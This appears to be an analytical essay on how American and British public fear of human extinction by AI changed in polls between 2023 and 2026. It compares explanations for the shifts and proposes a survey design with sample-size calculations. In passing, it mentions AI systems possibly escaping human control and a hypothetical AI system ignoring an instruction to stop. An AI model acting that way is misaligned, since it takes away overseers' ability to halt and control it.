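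The first half of the table fits the idea that fear fades after warnings, since concern was highest just after the open letter and lowest in 2024. But YouGov had not asked the question before the letter, so we can't tell whether the letter raised concern at all. Fear was already high in Monmouth's January 2023 poll, before the letter, perhaps because ChatGPT had come out two months earlier.

The extinction statement came out at the end of May 2023, after YouGov's first two polls. Six months later, concern was three points lower than in April. Either the statement's effect had worn off by then, or it was too small to offset whatever was lowering concern. Rethink Priorities found little change in daily worry just after the statement.

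The year 2024 was quieter, but it still brought warnings and advances. In May, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about extreme risks from AI. In September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through hard problems step by step, and less than three months later YouGov recorded its lowest figure. So if advances raise fear, they must be advances that ordinary people notice. Someone who uses AI to write birthday messages may not notice that a new model can solve harder physics problems.

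The recovery is harder to match to an event. YouGov's figure rose from 37% to 43% between March and late June 2025. *AI 2027*, which describes how AI might escape human control within a few years, came out that April, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the media attention it received as short-lived. They also report that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after ChatGPT's launch, despite the open letter, the extinction statement and the summit. People can hear a warning without searching for more about it, but the search figures show no surge of interest in extinction in the spring of 2025.

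The warnings of September 2026 came too late to explain the recovery, because YouGov had finished its April survey five months before Coxon resigned. General unease was also growing before September, at least among young adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), which is based on a survey from late June.

### September 2026

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By early October, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026),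 leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

Many reports presented the polls that followed as a response to these warnings. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described *Politico*'s result as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", and Landymore wrote that most Americans believed what AI leaders had told them. That may be true, but *Politico*'s respondents might have given the same answers in August.

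Pollsters also follow the news. Two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, in a one-question poll titled *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026). YouGov's first American poll on the subject, in April 2023, also came soon after a famous warning. If pollsters ask about extinction mainly when it is in the headlines, their results will overstate how worried people usually are. A survey with dates fixed a year in advance would avoid this problem.

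The evidence of a change in September is mixed. YouGov reported that Americans' concerns about AI were rising quickly and, after that month's warnings, that Britons were increasingly worried. But other pollsters repeated two questions in the United States and found little change. Americans were no more likely than in March to expect AI to harm their own daily lives, and the share who saw AI as bad for society rose by only three points from August. Neither question was about extinction, so the warnings may still have increased that fear. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives suggest that overall concern about extinction was higher in September than in April, but the rise could have come at any time in those five months.

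### Why timing can't separate warnings from advances

Advances in AI often prompt warnings, and a survey taken after both can't show which of them worried people, even if the survey dates match the events perfectly. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the open letter asking companies to pause work on anything more powerful appeared eight days later. Coxon warned of further advances, accusing AI companies of racing towards AI that improves itself.

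The best natural test would be a period with advances in AI but no prominent warnings, or the reverse. The year 2024 comes closest, with steady advances and fewer prominent warnings, and fear of extinction fell. This slightly favours warnings as the explanation. But fear would also have fallen if people respond to how surprising advances are. ChatGPT and GPT-4 astonished people who had never spoken to a capable machine, whereas the models of 2024 may have seemed familiar.

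There is some evidence that people respond to effects they can see. Discussing its June 2026 poll, The Argument reported that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries where AI is already most common. This comparison is about jobs and shows opinion at only one point in time, but it fits the idea that people worry more about a danger once it stops being theoretical.

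Another YouGov question could help test this explanation. According to Our World in Data, YouGov asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. If advances in AI drive fear of extinction, the share who say yes should have dipped or levelled off in 2024 and risen in the first half of 2025, before or at the same time as the fear did. If the share rose steadily throughout, advances alone would not explain why fear fell.

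An experiment would be better still. Researchers could randomly assign people to see a new AI system doing something impressive, an expert's warning, or both, then ask everyone about extinction risk the same day and again three months later. This would measure the two effects separately and show how fast each fades.

### Whether nearer harms push out fear of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Three of the four work for the Seismic Foundation or the Centre for Future Generations, and they aim to find messages that will mobilise the public to demand regulation.

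In October 2025, a study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest overall.

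Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could pull down its average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI as a therapist did so badly that excluding it raised the theme's score to about zero. Still, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, so people probably do find everyday harms more compelling.

That doesn't show that everyday harms displace fear of extinction, because respondents had to choose between messages. Someone badly frightened of both unemployment and extinction still had to pick one. The test also measured which messages would move people to act, and people may be more willing to sign a petition about their children's safety than one about human extinction because they think it is more likely to achieve something.

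Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people judge existential and immediate AI risks separately rather than dividing a fixed amount of worry between them. Reading about extinction did not reliably make people care less about bias or job losses. Ratings of the two kinds of risk also formed separate groups in the statistical analysis.

They tested whether news about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Displacement could explain the fall after 2023 only if the reverse happened, with immediate harms distracting people from extinction. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, so the same data could be used to check whether those participants came to see extinction as less likely. But the published regressions concern the headlines about existential risk.

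The trends are more direct evidence against displacement. Between July 2023 and August 2024, workers' concern about their jobs hardly changed in YouGov's polling, so growing worry about jobs can't have displaced fear of extinction. When fear of extinction recovered, worry about jobs rose too. Over almost the same period, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a 14-point rise in the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities.

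Displacement fits young adults better and might partly explain their change in views, because their concern about extinction fell while their worry about jobs grew. But people can have both fears at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose greatest worry about AI was losing his job, also brought up the film *Terminator* to reporters, saying, "People relate to that."

### Comparing the explanations

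A good explanation should predict both the fall after 2023 and the recovery by April 2026, without extra assumptions that nobody has checked.

| Explanation | Does it predict the fall? | Does it predict the recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Growing familiarity | Yes, but probably only a small one | No, because familiarity kept growing |
| Education | Barely, because it changes too slowly | No |
| News and warnings | Yes, if the fear fades over many months | Only if new warnings reached people by mid-2025 |
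| Visible advances | Only if AI seemed to stall in 2024 | Yes, if people noticed the advances of 2025 |
| Nearer harms | No, because worry about jobs was flat | No, because worry about jobs grew |

News and visible advances in AI are the strongest explanations, mainly because both can come and go, but neither can be confirmed without more evidence. Testing them would require a monthly count of how many people saw news about extinction, especially in the first half of 2025, and a measure of how capable the public thought AI was at the time. Without these measurements, a writer could explain any rise or fall in concern by claiming that the amount of news had changed to match.

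An explanation that combines opposing influences, such as familiarity that calms people and advances that alarm them, can fit almost any trend, depending on which influence is stronger at the time. A good fit is therefore weaker evidence for the combination than it would be for either explanation alone. Researchers can test the combination only if they measure each influence separately.

None of the explanations easily accounts for why young adults became less concerned about extinction while older people became more concerned, either. Warnings and advances reached people of all ages. Perhaps young people heard the arguments earlier than older people did. A survey could test this by asking people when they first heard that AI might end humanity.

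The political divide is also hard to explain by advances in AI or warnings about it. YouGov found a large rise in concern about extinction among liberals but not among conservatives, although both groups had lived through the same advances and could have heard the same warnings.

Differences in AI use alone can't explain the divide. YouGov (2026) found in March that 18% of very liberal Americans used AI regularly, compared with 28% of very conservative ones. Even if regular use removed all fear of extinction, and everyone else in the two groups was equally worried, that difference in use would create at most a ten-point gap in fear. The gap between liberals and conservatives in September was 17 points.

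Politicians may have influenced how liberals and conservatives reacted to the news. President Trump opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes". People often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from leaders they trust, so the same warning could alarm liberals and leave conservatives unmoved.

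However, this divide seems too recent to explain the earlier recovery. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political views had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. In April 2026, when YouGov's national figure had already recovered, Democrats and Republicans were only four points apart on extinction. Politics may have contributed to the rise among liberals, but something else probably made Americans more worried before that.

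## Deciding what a change in worry shows

Even if polls showed beyond reasonable doubt that fewer people fear extinction by AI than a year ago, that alone would not show that AI products had become safer, that people now understood the technology, or that voters would no longer mind if a bill to regulate it were dropped.

### Whether the danger has changed

Public worry is weak evidence about the danger because nobody has yet seen humanity lose control of AI, so most people have to rely on news reports, films and what experts tell them. Worry may rise after a real event, for example if an AI system ignores an instruction to stop. But anyone who has read a good investigation of that event will learn little more about the danger from a poll showing the rise.

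A rise in worry can be weak evidence that the danger has grown. Suppose worry rises in 60% of the years when the danger grows and in 50% of the years when it doesn't, because alarming stories appear in both. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger had grown should raise that estimate to only about 55% after learning that worry has risen.

Public opinion also doesn't follow progress in AI very closely. In March 2024, 58% of Americans told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so. The share was 60% a year later and 54% in April 2026 (YouGov, *AI*, 2026), although AI had improved a great deal by then. The drop after March 2025 is about twice its standard error. Over the same period, concern about extinction rose from 37% to 45%, which is slight evidence against the idea that visible advances in AI caused the rise.

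In the April 2026 survey, 26% thought AI was already better than professionals at scientific research, and 28% thought it would be in ten years. Either many people expect AI to barely improve, or they hurried through two long lists of abilities. Neither suggests that their fear of extinction is based on a careful forecast.

Treating polls as a measure of danger gives odd results for jobs too. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% by April 2026. The real threat to jobs is unlikely to have fallen by a third in ten months and then regained more than half of that drop in the next ten.

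Polls are more informative about things people have seen for themselves than about extinction, which no one has experienced. The share of Americans who told YouGov that a friend had lost a job, hours or pay because of AI rose from 3% in March 2025 to 6% in April 2026. Some may be wrong about the cause, but reports like these could reveal a change before official statistics do.

Worry can also change the risk itself. The risk may fall if worried voters persuade a government to require better safety tests, and it may grow if people relax too early.

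### Whether people understand AI better

A person may worry less because they have learned how AI companies test their systems, or because they wrongly believe that every system has an off switch that always works. A researcher has to test what people know to tell these apart. Treating lower worry as proof of understanding is circular, because it assumes that the danger is small.

Asking people how well they understand AI isn't enough either. In August 2025, 62% told YouGov they understood a great deal or a fair amount about what AI is, and 55% said the same about the issues surrounding it. Among adults under 30, 34% said they understood a great deal about what AI is, compared with 5% of those aged 65 and over. Young people may well know more, but the gap could also reflect greater confidence.

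Self-ratings can also produce a false trend. In March 2024, 46% of Americans told YouGov they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI. The 62% from August 2025 is not evidence of rapid learning since then, because that question was about understanding what AI is, which is easier to claim than knowing a lot about it.

A researcher also cannot assume that people have become more familiar with AI just because time has passed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of American adults who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July. The share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. Growing use therefore could not explain a fall in worry over those months. Summer holidays may explain some of the drop in use, since many people use AI for work or study.

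Researchers would get better evidence by asking the same factual questions in each survey and checking whether worry fell most among the people whose answers improved. Even if it did, this would show only that learning those facts was associated with less worry, not that the less worried people were right about the risk of extinction.

### Whether people want more regulation

In three surveys, YouGov asked Americans both whether AI should be more regulated and whether they were concerned that it would end the human race.

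| Survey | Want more regulation | Want much more | Not sure about regulation | Concerned about extinction | Not sure about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–18 March 2024 | 67% | 41% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 71% | 41% | 14% | 37% | 15% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 75% | 48% | 11% | 45% | 18% |

(The second column includes the people in the third.)

In the first year, demand for regulation rose by four points while concern about extinction fell by two, but either change could be due to chance. In the second year, both rose. Over the whole period, demand for regulation rose by eight points, about three times the standard error of that change. Three surveys are too few to show whether the two opinions move together.

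Demand for more regulation rose by eight points, and the share of people who were unsure fell by the same amount. Among people who gave an opinion, 83% wanted more regulation in 2024 and 2025, and 84% did in 2026. The most likely explanation is that undecided people made up their minds, mostly in favour of regulation, as others had before them. The best sign of a link with fear of extinction is that the share wanting "much more" regulation rose by seven points in the second year, when that fear was also growing.

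Fear of extinction may not be the main reason people want more regulation of AI. In April 2026, young and old adults were about equally concerned about extinction, but 68% of those under 30 wanted more regulation, compared with 83% of those aged 65 and over. People can also want rules because of deepfakes, privacy or jobs, so a fall in fear of extinction wouldn't show that they had stopped wanting them. Some of the demand may not be specific to AI, since YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) found that 58% wanted more regulation of the technology industry as a whole.

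The same survey found that only 26% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. Many people therefore want the government to regulate AI but doubt it can do so well.

Support for regulation in general also shows little about support for particular laws, so a minister who wants to know whether voters support a bill has to ask them about that bill. Three-quarters of the people YouGov polled in April 2026 wanted more regulation, but they were divided on whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws: 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure.

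### What officials think

Laws depend on politicians, whose views may differ from the public's. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and cities. They put the same questions to 524 officials in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and to 504 in May and June 2023.

Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase of about six times its standard error. Among Republicans, it rose from 43% to 68%. The share of officials expecting AI's overall impact to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Over roughly the same period, public unease grew from 38% to 52% in Pew's surveys.

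Officials and the public moved in the same direction that time, but officials still need to be surveyed separately, because two officials who are equally worried can vote in opposite ways. Democratic and Republican officials had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about what to do. Many officials also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years.

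About two-thirds of the officials had a college degree, and more than 70% of those who gave their gender were men, so they were not a cross-section of the country. The share of Republicans grew from 55% to 59% between the two surveys. That should have slightly lowered support for regulation, so a change in party balance can't explain the rise in support. Each survey used a new random sample, so the results don't show how many officials changed their minds.

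The second survey also took place before most of the fall in public fear of extinction, so it can't show whether officials later relaxed too. Even worried legislators may pass laws on other AI issues. Hatz and colleagues note that American states enacted 14 AI laws in 2023, including rules on police use of AI, profiling and deepfakes in political advertising.

### Whether opinion has settled

A poll can give the same figure year after year even when people change their minds, because opposite changes can cancel out. Pew Research Center's national figure for people more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but the share fell by nine points among Republicans and rose from 46% to 51% among Democrats.

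Individuals can also change their answers without affecting the total. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys of 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by only about two points, which may have been chance. The correlation between their first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 not at all. So quite a few people must have changed their answers in four months, though careless answers account for some of that. Their reports of how often they used AI were only slightly more stable, with a correlation of 0.66.

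Opinion can change much faster on a newer subject. In the same four months, opposition to building data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

Americans show little sign of making up their minds about extinction. The "not sure" share was 16% in March 2024 and 18% in April 2026, while on regulation it fell steadily. In all three YouGov surveys, about half of respondents chose "somewhat concerned" or "not very concerned", the two middle answers, and only about a third chose "very" or "not at all". A middle answer can reflect a firm view that the danger is moderate, but if one in ten of the "not very concerned" moved up to "somewhat concerned", the total share concerned would rise by two points.

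Few people seem to think about the subject often. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody mentions technology. In August 2025, YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and only 16% chose AI, compared with 55% who chose nuclear war. Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about extinction by AI. A persuasive politician or a frightening event could still change many of those people's minds.

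One way to test how firmly people hold a view is to give them counterarguments. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes a survey that presented the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Respondents were receptive to it, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that Congress was considering. This suggests that support for regulation is fairly firm. A similar test for fear of extinction would give people the best arguments on both sides and question them again a month later.

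### A study that could answer these questions

A better study would include two main questions in every wave. One would be about how likely humans are to lose control of AI permanently within the next 50 years. The other would be YouGov's question about extinction, copied word for word to extend the existing series. The study should also ask about one or two specific laws, because neither main question measures demand for regulation.

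The researchers would recruit people by choosing home addresses at random, as Pew Research Center (2025) does, and question them every six months on dates fixed in advance, adding a new random sample each time. Returning members' answers would show who had changed their minds, and comparing them with new recruits' answers would show whether the panel still resembled the public. It might not, because worried people may drop out and repeated questions may make members think about AI more than other people do. If 45% of returning members were concerned but only 40% of new recruits were, the researchers couldn't rely on the panel alone for the national figure.

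Use, knowledge and news exposure each need their own measure:

- For use, people would report how often they had used AI in the past month.
- For knowledge, they would take a short test with right and wrong answers.
- For news, they would pick out the stories they had seen from a list that included an invented one, to catch people who claim to have seen everything.

A random quarter of each sample would get a questionnaire with one thing changed, and the rest would always get the standard version. For example, the changed version might ask the extinction question first instead of last. Comparing the two groups would then measure the effect of question order, which makes YouGov's early figures hard to interpret.

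This study still couldn't prove that using AI or reading the news changes how much people worry, because people choose whether to do either. But it could weaken some explanations by showing which change came first.

### How many people to ask

The sample has to be large enough to detect a change that matters. Suppose about 40% of people are concerned and the researchers want to detect a change of five points. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With a new simple random sample in each wave, the number of people needed per wave is:

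n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who are concerned in the two waves. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,530 people per wave. A fall to 35% takes about 1,470, so roughly 1,500 people per wave is enough.

Weighting raises that number from 1,500 to about 2,500, because YouGov's April 2026 weights imply a design effect of 1.65. The March 2025 weights were more uneven, with a design effect of about 1.85, which would require nearly 2,800. Randomly sampling addresses wouldn't avoid the problem. Annenberg's summer survey did that and still had a design effect of 1.67.

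YouGov's surveys of about 1,100 people are much smaller than this. With the April 2026 weights, two surveys of that size have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a real five-point change. The change would have to be about seven and a half points for that chance to reach 80%.

Measuring changes within age groups takes even more people, but it matters because young and old Americans seem to have moved in opposite directions. Detecting a ten-point change takes about a quarter as many people as detecting a five-point one, so a sample of 2,500 could reveal a ten-point change in each of four equal age groups. Detecting a five-point change in every group would take about 10,000 people. Because of the wording experiment, the researchers would also need about 3,300 people in total to get 2,500 answers to the standard questionnaire.

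Questioning the same people again makes up for some of this. The 95% range for the rise in opposition to data centres was 9.7 points wide when Annenberg compared its two full samples, but 7.1 points when it compared each person's two answers. Separate samples would need to be almost twice as large to produce a range that narrow. The gain was smaller on Annenberg's other questions, but a panel of 2,500 should detect changes of less than five points, even after some members drop out. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents from spring to summer.

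### Reporting the change

A reader needs to know what the pollster asked, whom, when and how many, and how uncertain the change is. YouGov's margins of error were 3.9 points in March 2024 and 3.8 in April 2026, which gives a margin of about 5.4 points for the change. A correct report would read:

In YouGov's online surveys of US adult citizens, the share who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race rose from 39% (14–18 March 2024, 1,073 respondents) to 45% (31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 respondents). The 95% margin of error for this six-percentage-point increase is about 5.4 points.
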